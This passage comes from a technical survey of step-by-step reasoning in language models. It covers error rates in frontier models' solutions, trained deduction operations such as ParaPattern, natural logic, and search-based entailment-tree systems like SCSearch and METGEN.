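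Yeadon and colleagues counted errors in numbered solutions written by three frontier models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, but 24 of those (16 percent) contained at least one false claim.

Most of these errors were harmless. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not affect the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions, those about the violin mute and the numbers below 14, which is about 1 percent of the right answers.

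Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79 percent of cases, so the count of 24 is uncertain. Annotators looked for false statements and did not count plausible but unsupported claims as errors. A logician would call many of those claims invalid steps, so the share of right answers with an invalid step could be well above 16 percent.

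Wang and colleagues found more flaws in a weaker model's solutions. Nemotron 3 Super reached the right answer in 1,536 of its 1,920 competition solutions, but the panel flagged a consequential defect in 505 of these, or 33 percent. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them "fatal", compared with 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal, in solutions with wrong answers. A right answer is therefore good evidence that a chain has fewer serious errors, but it may still have some.

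The panel had four open-weight models, and Wang and colleagues say that its verdicts are not ground truth. On a separate set of proofs labelled by people, a similar panel of five found 75 percent of the wrong steps, and about 80 percent of the steps it flagged were wrong. Around four in ten steps in that set were wrong. Errors are much rarer in the competition solutions, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the flags there.

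Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite an earlier study in which models' answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning. In their own tests, models did very well at guessing whether a proof was correct but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. The 2025 benchmark in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* gives full credit only to solutions that have the right answer and pass four separate judges of the steps.

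Language models that judge reasoning are easily swayed by the final answer. In one case from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a model detected that the steps in a pupil's solution were in reverse order but still gave full marks because the answer was right. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models flawed solutions and presented each solution's own wrong answer as "known correct". The share of solutions they flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when the models were given no answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), two models agreed on the rigour of 228 out of 239 solutions with right answers, but this doesn't show that their judgements were correct, because two judges can share a bias.

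### A low error rate and a check on one chain

If a frontier model's argument fails for only about 1 percent of its right answers, a good enough model may need no guarantee for many purposes. People trust engineers and doctors because of their record, without asking for a proof of each conclusion. A low error rate is enough when mistakes do little harm or when someone can test the answer directly.

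But the 1 percent figure applies only to answers known to be right. Someone who asks a new question doesn't know whether the answer is right, and may want to read the chain for that reason. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, each of the 83 wrong answers came with at least one error in the reasoning. Another 24 solutions had right answers but flawed reasoning, so 107 of the 237 solutions, or 45 percent, contained an error.

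An error rate also describes a collection of chains, and it applies to a new chain only if that chain is similar to those in the collection. The questions on which people most need help may be harder or stranger than any in a benchmark. To measure the error rate on those questions, researchers would first need another way to judge the steps.

A check works on one particular chain. Suppose a checker accepts a chain only if every step fits a sound rule. Then

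P(the chain has an invalid step | the checker accepts it) = 0,

no matter which model wrote the chain or how often that model is wrong. For a chain as short as the one about Earth's gravity, a reader can apply such a check by hand.

When the checker is itself a trained model, that probability is no longer zero. Fable 5, the best of the eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as checkers, flagged 73 percent of the flawed solutions and only 4 percent of the clean ones without seeing the correct answers. About 19 percent of the solutions it passed still contained an error. This is much better than 45 percent, but a reader still can't tell whether a particular chain that passed is among the 19 percent.

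Having a model check its own steps may not help. When Kwon and colleagues tried this with five small and mid-sized models, average accuracy fell from 76.7 to 75.2 percent. A separate model they trained to check each step against the source passages raised it to 85.6 percent.

A model's low error rate doesn't guarantee that readers can check its reasoning. A very reliable model may jump from premises to conclusion in a way no reader can follow, and an unreliable one may write a short proof that anyone can verify. Reducing errors still helps when there is a check, since a better model writes more chains that pass. But a useful checker must also accept a good share of the valid reasoning people want, and most of that is written in ordinary sentences rather than the fixed forms that proof rules need.

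## Turning a proof rule into an operation on sentences

Modus ponens works only if exactly the same P appears in both premises. English sentences rarely match that closely, since one may mention "cryptographic systems" and the next "encryption protocols". Bostrom and colleagues wanted operations that would produce the conclusion despite such differences. Their method, ParaPattern, trains a separate model for each operation, and they tried it on substitution and contraposition.

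Substitution applies a general statement to a particular case. For example, "The Green Bay Packers play in the NFL" and "NFL teams play from September to January" together imply that the Packers play from September to January. Contraposition swaps the two halves of a single premise and negates both, turning "Conditions that lack genetic causes aren't hereditary" into "Conditions that are hereditary have genetic causes".

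### What an operation computes

In the paper's notation, the model for an operation G is a probability distribution, p_G(y | x₀, ..., xₙ). Given the premises x₀ to xₙ, it assigns a probability to every possible conclusion y. The model writes a conclusion one word or part of a word at a time, so the probability of a conclusion with m pieces is a product:

p_G(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × ... × p(yₘ | x, y₁, ..., yₘ₋₁)

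A proof rule yields no conclusion when the premises have the wrong form. A language model instead assigns probabilities to possible conclusions, and these add up to 1 whatever the premises are, so the model writes a sentence even if the premises are unrelated. Training can make invalid conclusions unlikely, but the definition of the distribution does not rule them out.

Bostrom and colleagues set three aims for these models:

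- **Consistency:** the conclusions should follow from the premises.
- **Robustness:** the model should cope with different ways of wording the premises.
- **Supervision economy:** a new operation should take little manual work.

Varied training examples make a model more robust, but variation also introduces errors, and too many errors make the model inconsistent. Paying experts to write examples would help with both variety and accuracy, but it would be expensive and would have to be repeated for each new operation. Templates can produce any number of correct examples, but the examples all sound alike. A program can't simply collect complete steps from the web either, because writers seldom state the premises and the conclusion together.

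### From a Wikipedia sentence to a training example

ParaPattern instead looks for sentences that contain the ingredients of a step and rearranges them. It has three phases.

The first phase is retrieval. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences, analyses 112 million sentences from English Wikipedia, and a search finds those that fit certain grammatical patterns. The six patterns for substitution match a plural noun followed by "such as", "like" or "including" and an example. The two patterns for contraposition match a plural subject narrowed by a phrase beginning with "that" or "with". A list of forbidden modifiers is used to remove subjects that would lead to invalid steps. This left about 44,000 sentences for substitution and 23,000 for contraposition. Parsing and indexing took about a day on one processor core, and each search took under an hour.

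In the second phase, a template cuts each sentence into pieces and reassembles them as premises and a conclusion. In the third, another language model paraphrases the premises twice, and the program adds the new versions to the training data.

Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Operations for Natural Language Deduction*, the first version of the paper, follow one sentence all the way through:

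1. The search finds "In Egypt, herbal teas such as Hibiscus tea are very popular."
2. The template turns it into two premises, "In Egypt, herbal teas are very popular" and "Hibiscus tea is a herbal tea". The conclusion to learn is "In Egypt, Hibiscus tea is very popular."
3. The paraphraser rewrites the premises as "Herbal teas are popular in Egypt" and "A herbal tea is called bing tea". The conclusion stays as it was.

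The last version is not a valid step because the paraphraser changed "hibiscus" to "bing", so the premises no longer mention hibiscus tea. Bostrom and colleagues noticed this kind of noise and suggested that it might help by training the model to write a clean conclusion from faulty input. When they used more paraphrases, or let the paraphraser choose less likely words, the model's conclusions became much less consistent. The model copied its premises more often when the paraphrases were fewer or more cautious.

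The template's own version also has a logical gap. The Wikipedia sentence says that hibiscus tea is popular, but once the template splits the sentence, that conclusion follows only if "herbal teas are very popular" means that every herbal tea is. Most readers would accept the step, but herbal teas could be popular as a group even if hardly anyone drank a particular one. Some of the training data therefore contains steps that are plausible but not valid.

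Bostrom and colleagues used these examples to train BART-Large, a model that reads one text and writes another. It had already learned from a large amount of text by filling in missing passages. They gave it the premises in random order and trained it to write the conclusion, going through the data only once because further passes made it fit the templates too closely. Training took at most an hour per operation on two graphics cards.

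### Tests with altered wording

To test robustness, Bostrom and colleagues wrote 75 examples for substitution and 60 for contraposition. Each set includes 15 control examples that fit the training template. The rest reword the controls, with 15 examples for each kind of change, so that a drop in the score reflects the wording and not a change of subject.

One control for substitution has the premises "RSA is a cryptographic system" and "Cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely", and concludes that RSA lets people exchange messages securely. A control for contraposition starts from "Pesticides that contain DDT have harmful effects on birds" and concludes that pesticides without harmful effects on birds do not contain DDT.

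The contraposition step is valid if the premise is about all such pesticides. Let P(x) mean that x is a pesticide, D(x) that it contains DDT and H(x) that it has harmful effects on birds. The premise is ∀x((P(x) ∧ D(x)) → H(x)), and the conclusion is ∀x((P(x) ∧ ¬H(x)) → ¬D(x)). Take any pesticide that has no harmful effects on birds. If it contained DDT, the premise would imply that it does have harmful effects, which is a contradiction. So it doesn't contain DDT. (Contraposition is less safe for ordinary "if" sentences, as the next section but one explains.)

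The table gives the percentage of conclusions rated valid. The last column is for a model trained on the templates alone, without paraphrases.

| Wording of the premises | ParaPattern | No paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitution** | | |
| Control | 96 | 100 |
| "Encryption protocols" in place of "cryptographic systems" in one premise | 87 | 53 |
| "Dominant cryptographic systems include RSA" | 86 | 13 |
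| Both kinds of change together | 75 | 7 |
| A second verb that has to change from plural to singular | 93 | 100 |
| Average | 87 | 55 |
| **Contraposition** | | |
| Control | 100 | 93 |
| "Pesticides containing DDT" | 87 | 0 |
| "DDT-containing pesticides" | 58 | 0 |
| "Aren't safe for birds" in place of "have harmful effects" | 75 | 60 |
| Average | 80 | 38 |

Both models handled the controls well. Without paraphrases, however, the model had mostly learned to recognise the template, and it fell back on copying when the wording changed. The first version of the paper measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text likely:

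perplexity of y = p_G(y | x)^(−1/m)

When the substitution premises contained both kinds of change, the model without paraphrases had a perplexity of 8.37 for the correct conclusion and 1.21 for a repetition of the premises. ParaPattern had a lower perplexity for the conclusion (1.71) than for the repetition (2.51). BART's original training probably explains why the first model favoured repetition, since filling in gaps in a text mostly involves reproducing what is already there.

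Other kinds of training data worked far worse. GPT-2 with no special training and a BART model trained on MNLI averaged between 1 and 6 percent on these tests. A third model was trained on about 135,000 proof steps from ProofWriter, the dataset with the example about Charlie. Those steps are valid, but a small set of templates generated their language. The model scored 4 percent on substitution and 0 percent on contraposition, so training on many valid steps was not enough by itself.

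Each kind of wording has only 15 examples, so small differences could easily be chance, such as ParaPattern's 96 percent on the substitution controls against 100 percent without paraphrases. The difference between 86 and 13 percent is too large to be explained by chance.

The rewording also changes what "valid" means. "RSA is a cryptographic system" and "encryption protocols let people exchange messages securely" don't imply that RSA lets people exchange messages securely without the further premise that cryptographic systems are encryption protocols. The operation uses that premise without stating it. This is necessary for it to be useful with ordinary English, but it means that applying the operation requires judging which phrases mean the same thing as well as following a rule.

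### Tests on science facts

Bostrom and colleagues wrote those examples to fit their two operations. They also ran the substitution model on pairs of facts that others had put together in the QASC and EntailmentBank science datasets.

On 100 pairs from QASC, 73 percent of ParaPattern's conclusions were valid, compared with 16 percent for the model without paraphrases. A BART model trained on about 8,000 human-written examples from QASC itself reached 77 percent, and one trained on about 3,000 human-written steps from EntailmentBank reached 72 percent. ParaPattern was trained without human-written steps but did about as well as these two BART models, and differences this small could be due to chance.

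Of the 100 steps sampled from EntailmentBank, 41 were substitutions as that dataset defines them. ParaPattern and the model trained on EntailmentBank both got 85 percent of these right. With 41 examples, the true rate for each could be from about 72 to 93 percent. ParaPattern did much worse on the other steps, which require operations it had not learned.

These scores depend on the judgement of one person, the first author, who rated the conclusions in shuffled order without knowing which model had written them. The last author also rated a subset of the QASC conclusions. The two disagreed somewhat about how to classify the failures but found similar shares of valid conclusions.

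Raters counted a conclusion as valid if it was "logically consistent with premises" and did more than repeat them. Read literally, this criterion is weaker than logical validity, because a statement can be consistent with the premises without following from them. But the raters had a separate category for conclusions that were true but unsupported, so they probably looked for support too.

The first version's sample outputs suggest that the standard may still have been loose in places. Some are clearly fine, such as the conclusion that coelenterates are aquatic, given that all cnidarians are aquatic and that cnidarians are also known as coelenterates. In another sample, given that dialysis may treat kidney failure and that dialysis cleans the blood with an artificial kidney, the model generated the conclusion that kidney failure often requires an artificial kidney, but "may treat" doesn't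 imply "often requires". The paper describes its samples in general as semantically consistent combinations of the premises but doesn't rate them individually.

The coelenterate example also shows how an operation differs from the proof rule it is modelled on. In logic, replacing a term with a synonym and applying a general rule to a named individual are separate inferences. The substitution model does both, because in English both replace one phrase with another.

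### Natural logic, an exact but narrower alternative

Older research had already found a way to reason directly with sentences. Natural logic describes valid inferences in terms of the words and grammar of a sentence, without translating the whole sentence into a formula. Its roots go back to Aristotle's syllogisms. In a version from 2009, MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, start from seven relations between words, which they define by treating the meaning of each word as a set:

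| Relation | Example | What it means for the sets |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | They are the same |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | The first lies inside the second |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | The second lies inside the first |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | They don't overlap and together include everything |
| Alternation | cat, dog | They don't overlap but leave some things out |
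| Cover | animal, nonhuman | They overlap and together include everything |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | Any other case |

The same relations hold between sentences if we treat a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. To test whether a premise entails a conclusion, the method changes one into the other by small edits and tracks the relation as it goes.

The effect of an edit depends on the words around it. "Some parrots talk" entails "some birds talk", which replaces a specific word with a more general one. The word "no" reverses the direction, so "no fish talk" entails "no carp talk". Two reversals cancel out. "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes", because pants are a kind of clothes and both "nobody" and "without" reverse the direction.

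MacCartney and Manning use the method to show that "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle":

1. Replace "cat" with "dog". The two sentences exclude each other, so the relation is alternation.
2. Insert "not", which gives "Stimpy is not a dog". This edit produces negation, and alternation followed by negation makes forward entailment. The reason is that the situations in which Stimpy is a cat don't overlap with those in which Stimpy is a dog, so they all lie among those in which Stimpy is not a dog.
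3. Replace "dog" with "poodle". This would normally be a reverse entailment, since poodles are a kind of dog, but "not" turns it into a forward one. Two forward entailments in a row make another, so the premise entails the conclusion.

Combining relations in this way is exact set theory, but it often loses information. If x excludes y and y excludes z, then x and z could be the same, one could contain the other, or they could be unrelated. Of the 49 ways to combine two of the relations, 32 give a single relation and 17 leave several possible. When MacCartney and Manning combined relations at random, they lost all information after only five combinations on average.

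The method also has no general way to combine premises, which is what substitution does. It can get from "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal" only if someone has already entered "men are mortal" as a relation between words. It can't prove some fairly simple equivalences that first-order logic can. It also checks a proposed conclusion, whereas ParaPattern generates its own.

MacCartney and Manning's program, NatLog, combined relations by exact rules but used machine learning to predict how words are related, so its answers could be wrong. They tested it on FraCaS, a set of 346 inference problems designed by linguists, leaving out the 44 percent with more than one premise. It classified 70 percent of the rest correctly, including all but one of the problems about words like "every" and "some", and 89 percent of its claims of entailment were correct. On a test with longer, more natural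 texts, its accuracy was only 59 percent. MacCartney and Manning also gave no proof that their theory is sound. In principle, making the same edits in a different order could give incompatible answers, though they knew of no real expression that would cause this.

### Single-rule inference in later models

ParaPattern's scores are now mainly of historical interest. BART and GPT-2 date from 2019, and researchers soon began testing much larger models on individual rules without training them for that task.

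*LogicBench* (2024) covers 25 patterns of inference, with 20 short stories for each. Its simplest first-order pattern is close to substitution. For example, if all kings are greedy and Sam is a king, then Sam is greedy. Asked whether the correct conclusion followed, GPT-4 answered "yes" every time. It did much worse on modus tollens, which infers "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q", accepting the correct conclusion only 59 percent of the time in stories about particular events.

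Some of those failures may be due to how the stories are written. In one, Liam knows that he will order pizza if he finishes work early, but he decides against pizza. The official answer is that he did not finish early, but a reader could reasonably think that he finished early and changed his mind. On the propositional patterns, the group that includes this story, the three graduate students who took a sample of the test accepted the correct conclusion 84 percent of the time.

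In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked models directly, without stories, whether one sentence followed from others. They also used nonsense words, as in "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that a model couldn't rely on knowledge of the world. All 29 models made some basic mistakes with "if", "might" or "must", though larger models generally made fewer, and models did better when they reasoned in writing before answering.

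A common mistake is denying the antecedent, which infers "not Q" from "if P then Q" and "not P". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists an example that concludes you need not have a licence from the premises that if you want to drive a car, you must have a licence, and that you don't want to drive. This is invalid because the premises don't rule out another reason for needing a licence. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B accepted an invalid step of this kind even after seeing worked examples. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models with overall scores above 90 percent mostly coped with negation and longer lists of premises. GPT-4o was an exception, falling to chance or below on three patterns when it saw no examples.

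More recently, *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested whether models still benefit from being told the rules. It had them derive conclusions from ontologies, which are formal definitions of how concepts are related. On a medical ontology, OpenAI's o4-mini got 97 percent of its steps right in one condition and 93 percent in the other. Its proofs averaged seven or eight steps, and 93 and 86 percent of them were entirely correct, compared with the 80 and 60 percent expected if errors were independent. A small open model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, got only about half of its steps right. Adding the inference rules to the prompt clearly helped another open model, Qwen3-32B, but made much less difference to o4-mini, which suggests that o4-mini had largely learned the rules in training.

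This weakens the case for training a separate model for each operation. ParaPattern needed 44,000 retrieved sentences to teach BART one kind of step, and a strong general model can now perform many such steps without special training. Researchers still use named rules, but often for other purposes. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses modus ponens, modus tollens and the two fallacies that resemble them as a "logic localizer", a task for finding where models represent logical form. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) works with ten types of inference for EntailmentBank's sentences. Earlier research had defined these types as changes to a graph of each sentence's meaning. Defining a step on the graph is another way to handle the variety of English phrasing, but a program must first build the graph correctly.

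Modus tollens gives the same verdict on the same formulas every time, whereas a language model gives a distribution over outputs. Larger models have not removed this difference. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that a model may flag something as an error in one proof and ignore the same thing in another. Models also applied different standards when writing proofs and when checking them.

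## Building a chain by search over single steps

ParaPattern's substitution model derives a conclusion from two premises, but people chose the premises used to test it. A system that builds a whole chain also needs a controller to choose which statements to combine next and a way to detect when it has reached the answer.

The 2021 proposal to factor deduction into operations involves two separate ideas. The first is to hide the goal, the statement the chain is supposed to reach, from the model that writes each step. The model receives only that step's premises, so the goal can't directly influence what it writes. The second is to give each step a type, such as substitution, and each type its own model or instruction. A system can use either idea alone, and several systems from 2020 to 2022 combined them in different ways, so their results give some evidence about which idea makes steps valid.

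### Models that write the whole tree at once

The simplest way to produce an entailment tree is to train one model to write all of it. Dalvi and colleagues did this with EntailmentWriter, which receives numbered premises and a goal (the question and its answer rewritten as a statement) and writes the tree as one line of text. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the line combines sentences 2 and 5 into "eruptions block sunlight", then combines that with sentence 4 to reach the goal. The model writes a short code for the goal instead of spelling it out. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it can write this code before the tree contains enough evidence for the goal.

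They also tested whether a model of this kind can tell good trees from bad ones. They trained their own version on EntailmentBank, then gave it some goals that followed from the premises and some that didn't. A model that had learned what valid trees look like should have assigned lower probabilities to its trees for the unsupported goals. But in a random pair of one supported and one unsupported goal, the supported goal's tree had the higher average probability only 57 percent of the time, or 62 percent when the premises included irrelevant ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

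Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, found a related fault when they trained EntailmentWriter on ProofWriter's puzzles. The model's final step often helped answer the question but didn't follow from the statements it cited. The model has every premise and the goal in its input when it writes each step, so it can use a premise it doesn't cite or jump straight to the goal.

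### One step at a time in ProofWriter

Tafjord and colleagues had already compared two ways of writing proofs about small invented worlds like Charlie's. The all-at-once version receives the facts, the rules and the question, and writes an answer with a full proof. The iterative version receives only the facts and rules, and writes one new conclusion that follows from a single rule. The program adds this conclusion to the facts and runs the model again, until the model writes "None". The program then searches the conclusions for the statement in question or its negation.

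The training data follows the same pattern. If a set of facts and rules C implies three further facts, I₁, I₂ and I₃, it yields four training examples:

- C → I₁
- C, I₁ → I₂
- C, I₁, I₂ → I₃
- C, I₁, I₂, I₃ → "None"

The order is random, except that a conclusion never comes before another that it depends on.

The two versions did about equally well on proofs no deeper than those in their training data. A proof's depth is the number of steps on the longest path from a starting fact to the answer, so the proof that Charlie is quiet has depth three. When Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on problems up to depth three and tested them at depth five, the all-at-once version got 27 percent of the proofs right and the iterative version got 88 percent. The iterative version only has to repeat the same task more times for a deeper proof, whereas the all-at-once version has to write a longer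 proof than any it has seen.

The iterative version generates each step without the goal as input, but it has no controller that could use the goal to guide the search. Charlie's world also contains Erin, who is young, and a rule that anyone young and not kind is big. In the versions of the dataset that treat unprovable statements as false, Erin is not kind, so she is big, and therefore quiet. The program derives all this even when the question is about Charlie. Tafjord and colleagues call the method "inefficient and unguided". It is practical in their worlds, which have at most about 20 conclusions each, but far more statements follow from two dozen ordinary science facts.

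### SCSearch

SCSearch, which Bostrom and colleagues published in 2022, adds the missing guide. It has four parts:

- A queue holds pairs of statements that the system could combine.
- A heuristic, h({x₁, x₂}, g), receives a pair and the goal g, and gives the pair a score.
- A step model, p_S(y | x₁, x₂), receives only the pair and writes a conclusion y.
- An arrival test receives the conclusion and the goal, and estimates the probability that the conclusion entails the goal.

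The search begins with every pair of premises in the queue. It removes the highest-scoring pair, and the step model writes a conclusion from it. If the conclusion is new and the arrival test gives it a probability above 0.81, the search succeeds. Otherwise the program pairs the new conclusion with every premise and earlier conclusion, adds these pairs to the queue and repeats the process, up to 20 times.

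A small example with invented scores shows how this works. The goal is "Copper can be used to complete an electric circuit", and there are three premises:

- A: Copper is a metal.
- B: Metals conduct electricity.
- C: Materials that conduct electricity can complete a circuit.

The search then goes as follows:

1. The heuristic scores the three possible pairs: 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C.
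2. The program takes A and B. The step model receives those two sentences and writes D, "Copper conducts electricity."
3. The arrival test gives D a probability of 0.2, so the search continues.
4. The program adds three new pairs to the queue. D and C score 0.9, while D with A and D with B score close to zero because they lead nowhere new.
5. The program takes D and C, and the step model writes E, "Copper can complete a circuit."
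6. The arrival test gives E a probability of 0.97, and the search stops.

In the finished tree, A and B support D, and D and C support E. Starting with B and C would also have worked, since they imply that metals can complete a circuit, and combining that with A gives the result for copper.

Starting with A and C would be a mistake because, without B, they don't imply that copper can complete a circuit. But a step model writes something for any pair, and it might write that conclusion because it learned about copper wire from its original training text. The arrival test would then accept an invalid one-step proof. Hiding the goal therefore removes one source of invalid steps, but the model's background knowledge can still cause them.

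With 25 premises, the most in Bostrom and colleagues' tests, there are 300 pairs at the start and the system can try only 20, so the heuristic matters a great deal. When some of the premises were irrelevant, the system rarely reached the goal using heuristics that ignored it. The best heuristic was a model trained with pairs from EntailmentBank's trees as positive examples and the same pairs with one statement swapped for a random one as negative examples. Another heuristic relied on the fact that ParaPattern tends to copy its input when the premises don't fit together. It gave a pair a low score if the step model was likely to repeat the first premise.

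The arrival test also makes an inference, from the last conclusion to the goal, but with the goal in its input. On human-labelled pairs, 96 percent of those it accepted were correct, but it missed about a third of the real entailments. For example, it did not accept that "Sugar is soluble in water" entails that sugar cubes will dissolve in water. It did accept that a new moon on June 30 means that the *next* new moon is on June 30, which is false if there is an earlier one.

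### How many of the steps were valid

Bostrom and colleagues sampled 100 steps from each of three systems. Three people judged every step without knowing which system had produced it. A step passed if a reader could infer the conclusion from the premises with "minimal additional world knowledge", so the scores are closer to measuring plausibility than strict validity.

| System | Steps judged valid |
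|---|---|
| Model that writes the whole tree | 65.0% |
| SCSearch, step model trained on EntailmentBank only | 74.0% |
| SCSearch, step model also trained on ParaPattern's data | 82.3% |

Bostrom and colleagues estimate that, if errors are spread evenly, about 58 percent of the full system's trees would be error-free at these rates, compared with 35 percent of the whole-tree model's.

The middle row shows that about half of the 17-point gain came with factoring, the change from writing whole trees to searching over steps. The rest came with about 120,000 extra training examples, all of them substitutions. Chance can't easily explain the full gain, but with 100 steps per system, it could explain either half.

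The whole-tree model produces a complete tree for every goal, while SCSearch stops without an answer on about half. This ability to stop may explain some of SCSearch's advantage.

Many of its remaining errors came from combining statements that don't belong together. For example, the step model was given that earthquakes can change the earth's surface and that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", and it wrote that an earthquake changes the surface rapidly. Other errors followed from earlier ones. Two garbled statements about children inheriting scars led to the conclusion that parents will inherit a scar on both knees. Such errors are easy to trace because each conclusion depends on only two statements, which a reader can check without looking at the rest of the tree.

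### METGEN's typed modules

Hong and colleagues' METGEN, also from 2022, uses both ideas. It has a module for each of three types of inference:

- **Substitution:** from ∀x ∈ X, P(x) and a ∈ X, infer P(a). The chain about Earth's gravity is an example.
- **Conjunction:** from P(x) and Q(x), infer P(x) ∧ Q(x).
- **If-then:** from P(x) → Q(x) and P(x), infer Q(x). For example, if one thing requires another, the other is important to it. Star formation requires nuclear fusion, so nuclear fusion is important to star formation.

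All three patterns are valid, but the sentences that METGEN uses to illustrate them don't always fit. Its example of conjunction starts from the premises that chemical splashing can harm the eyes and that it sometimes occurs during experiments, and concludes that splashing during experiments can harm the eyes. The formula requires a single x with both properties, but the splashes that can harm the eyes and the splashes that occur during experiments could be different ones. Labelling a step with a type therefore doesn't ensure that it follows that type's pattern.

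Each module also has a backward form, which receives a conclusion and one premise and writes the other premise. Given "Earth's mass causes Earth's gravity" and "Earth is a planet", it should write that a planet's mass causes that planet's gravity. The new statement then becomes the target for the rest of the search. Because the backward modules receive the conclusion, METGEN doesn't fully hide the goal. A backward module writes whatever premise would complete the step, and that premise may be false. The program therefore has to match it to one of the supplied facts, using an automatic measure of similarity rather than a test of entailment.

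Given the goal, the controller discards facts that look irrelevant, picks the most promising 10 percent of possible steps, and after each round keeps the ten most promising partial trees. The program runs every type of inference module on each chosen pair of statements, and the controller ranks the results instead of choosing an inference type for each pair.

To train the modules, Hong and colleagues extended ParaPattern's method to conjunction and if-then sentences from Wikipedia, then trained further on EntailmentBank's steps. Those steps had no type labels, so they labelled 400 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was right 88 percent of the time.

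Three students then judged 100 steps from trees built with irrelevant facts among the premises. They rated 70 percent of METGEN's steps valid, against 38 percent of EntailmentWriter's. "Missing premises", where the conclusion depends on an available fact that the step doesn't cite, affected 17 percent of EntailmentWriter's steps and 2 percent of METGEN's. EntailmentWriter can use a fact without citing it because its input contains all the facts, while a METGEN module receives only the statements it is supposed to combine. Keeping the other premises out of the input probably matters here as much as hiding the goal.

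Whole trees improved less. The students rated 39 out of 100 METGEN trees as valid, compared with 26 for EntailmentWriter and 35 for EntailmentWriter-Iter, a variant that writes one step per run with the goal and all the facts in its input each time. The difference between 39 and 35 could easily be chance. EntailmentWriter-Iter achieved most of METGEN's gain over EntailmentWriter on whole trees without hiding the goal or assigning types to its steps.

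### Hiding the goal or typing the steps

Another line of work uses no types and hides the goal from the model when it writes an inference. *Selection-Inference* (2022) splits each step between two prompts to a language model. The first contains the question and all the statements, and the model selects some of them. The second contains only the selected statements, and the model writes what follows. In *Faithful Reasoning*, which builds on this method, Creswell and Shanahan trained a separate model for each half and added a third to decide when to stop.

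The systems compare like this:

| System | One step at a time | Goal in the step writer's input | Other premises in its input | Types of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| EntailmentWriter-Iter | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| ProofWriter, iterative | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Selection-Inference | Yes | No | No | None |
| SCSearch | Yes | No | No | None |
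| METGEN | Yes | Backward modules only | No | Three |

The most direct evidence about types comes from Hong and colleagues, who trained one model with a label for the type of each step and another without labels. They tested both on 275 steps whose premises people had chosen. Without labels, accuracy fell from 78.1 to 76.0 percent, a difference of about six steps. The share of trees that fully matched the annotators' versions fell from 27.4 to 25.9 percent. Hong and colleagues conclude that specifying the types is "crucial", but drops this small could be due to chance, and SCSearch produced mostly valid steps without any labels.

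This suggests that isolating each step does more for validity than naming its type. The evidence is not conclusive, for several reasons.

SCSearch doesn't use types when it runs, but its best version trained on examples of a single type, and those examples came with about half of its gain. Types may therefore help in making training data, even if labels add little afterwards. METGEN's experiment can't settle this, because both models it compared trained without the Wikipedia examples. Some of the labels were also wrong, since a classifier had supplied most of them, and better labels might have helped more. When people have already chosen two premises that fit together, the type of inference is usually obvious, so a label could matter more for the odd pairs that a controller sometimes picks.

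The evidence for hiding the goal is also indirect. SCSearch differs from a whole-tree model in at least four ways: it writes one step at a time, its step model doesn't see the goal, its step model doesn't see the other premises, and it can give up. No experiment in these papers changes only whether the step model receives the goal. A clean test would be to train four versions of one step model, one for each combination of goal (given or hidden) and type label (given or hidden), and have people judge the conclusions each version draws from the same pairs of premises.

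In one test, Creswell and Shanahan replaced the premises of EntailmentBank questions with premises from unrelated questions. Their own system then answered 9 percent correctly, while EntailmentWriter, extended to give answers, still got 23 percent. They take this as a sign that models like EntailmentWriter answer without reasoning from the premises. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing among four options would score about the same as EntailmentWriter did, and their own system could reply "unknown" instead of guessing.

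They also found that, on EntailmentBank questions with irrelevant premises, a model that wrote out its proof and answer freely made up facts in 60 percent of problems, while their own system and EntailmentWriter made up none. Both systems pick premises by number instead of writing them out. This seems to prevent made-up facts, since EntailmentWriter avoids them even though its input includes the goal.

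The goal can also influence a step through the choice of premises. In one of Creswell and Shanahan's sample outputs, the question is whether a certain mouse is green. One rule in the puzzle is that if something is green and needs the mouse, then the mouse eats the cow. Another is that anything that eats the cow is green. The selection model picked the first rule, along with the facts that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse. The inference model concluded that the mouse eats the cow. This step is invalid because the rule requires the same animal to be green and to need the mouse. The inference model never received the question, but the selection model did, and the premises it picked suggested a conclusion that would help answer it. The final answer was still correct, because a longer proof shows that the eagle is also green.

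Creswell and Shanahan say their design makes valid steps more likely but can't guarantee them. Given suitable premises, their inference model was almost always right on ProofWriter's simple sentences. On EntailmentBank's more varied English, it scored 64 percent in an automatic comparison with the annotators' conclusions.

### Planning and inference in later systems

These scores come from very old models, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would write the same steps. The split between planning and inference is still in use.

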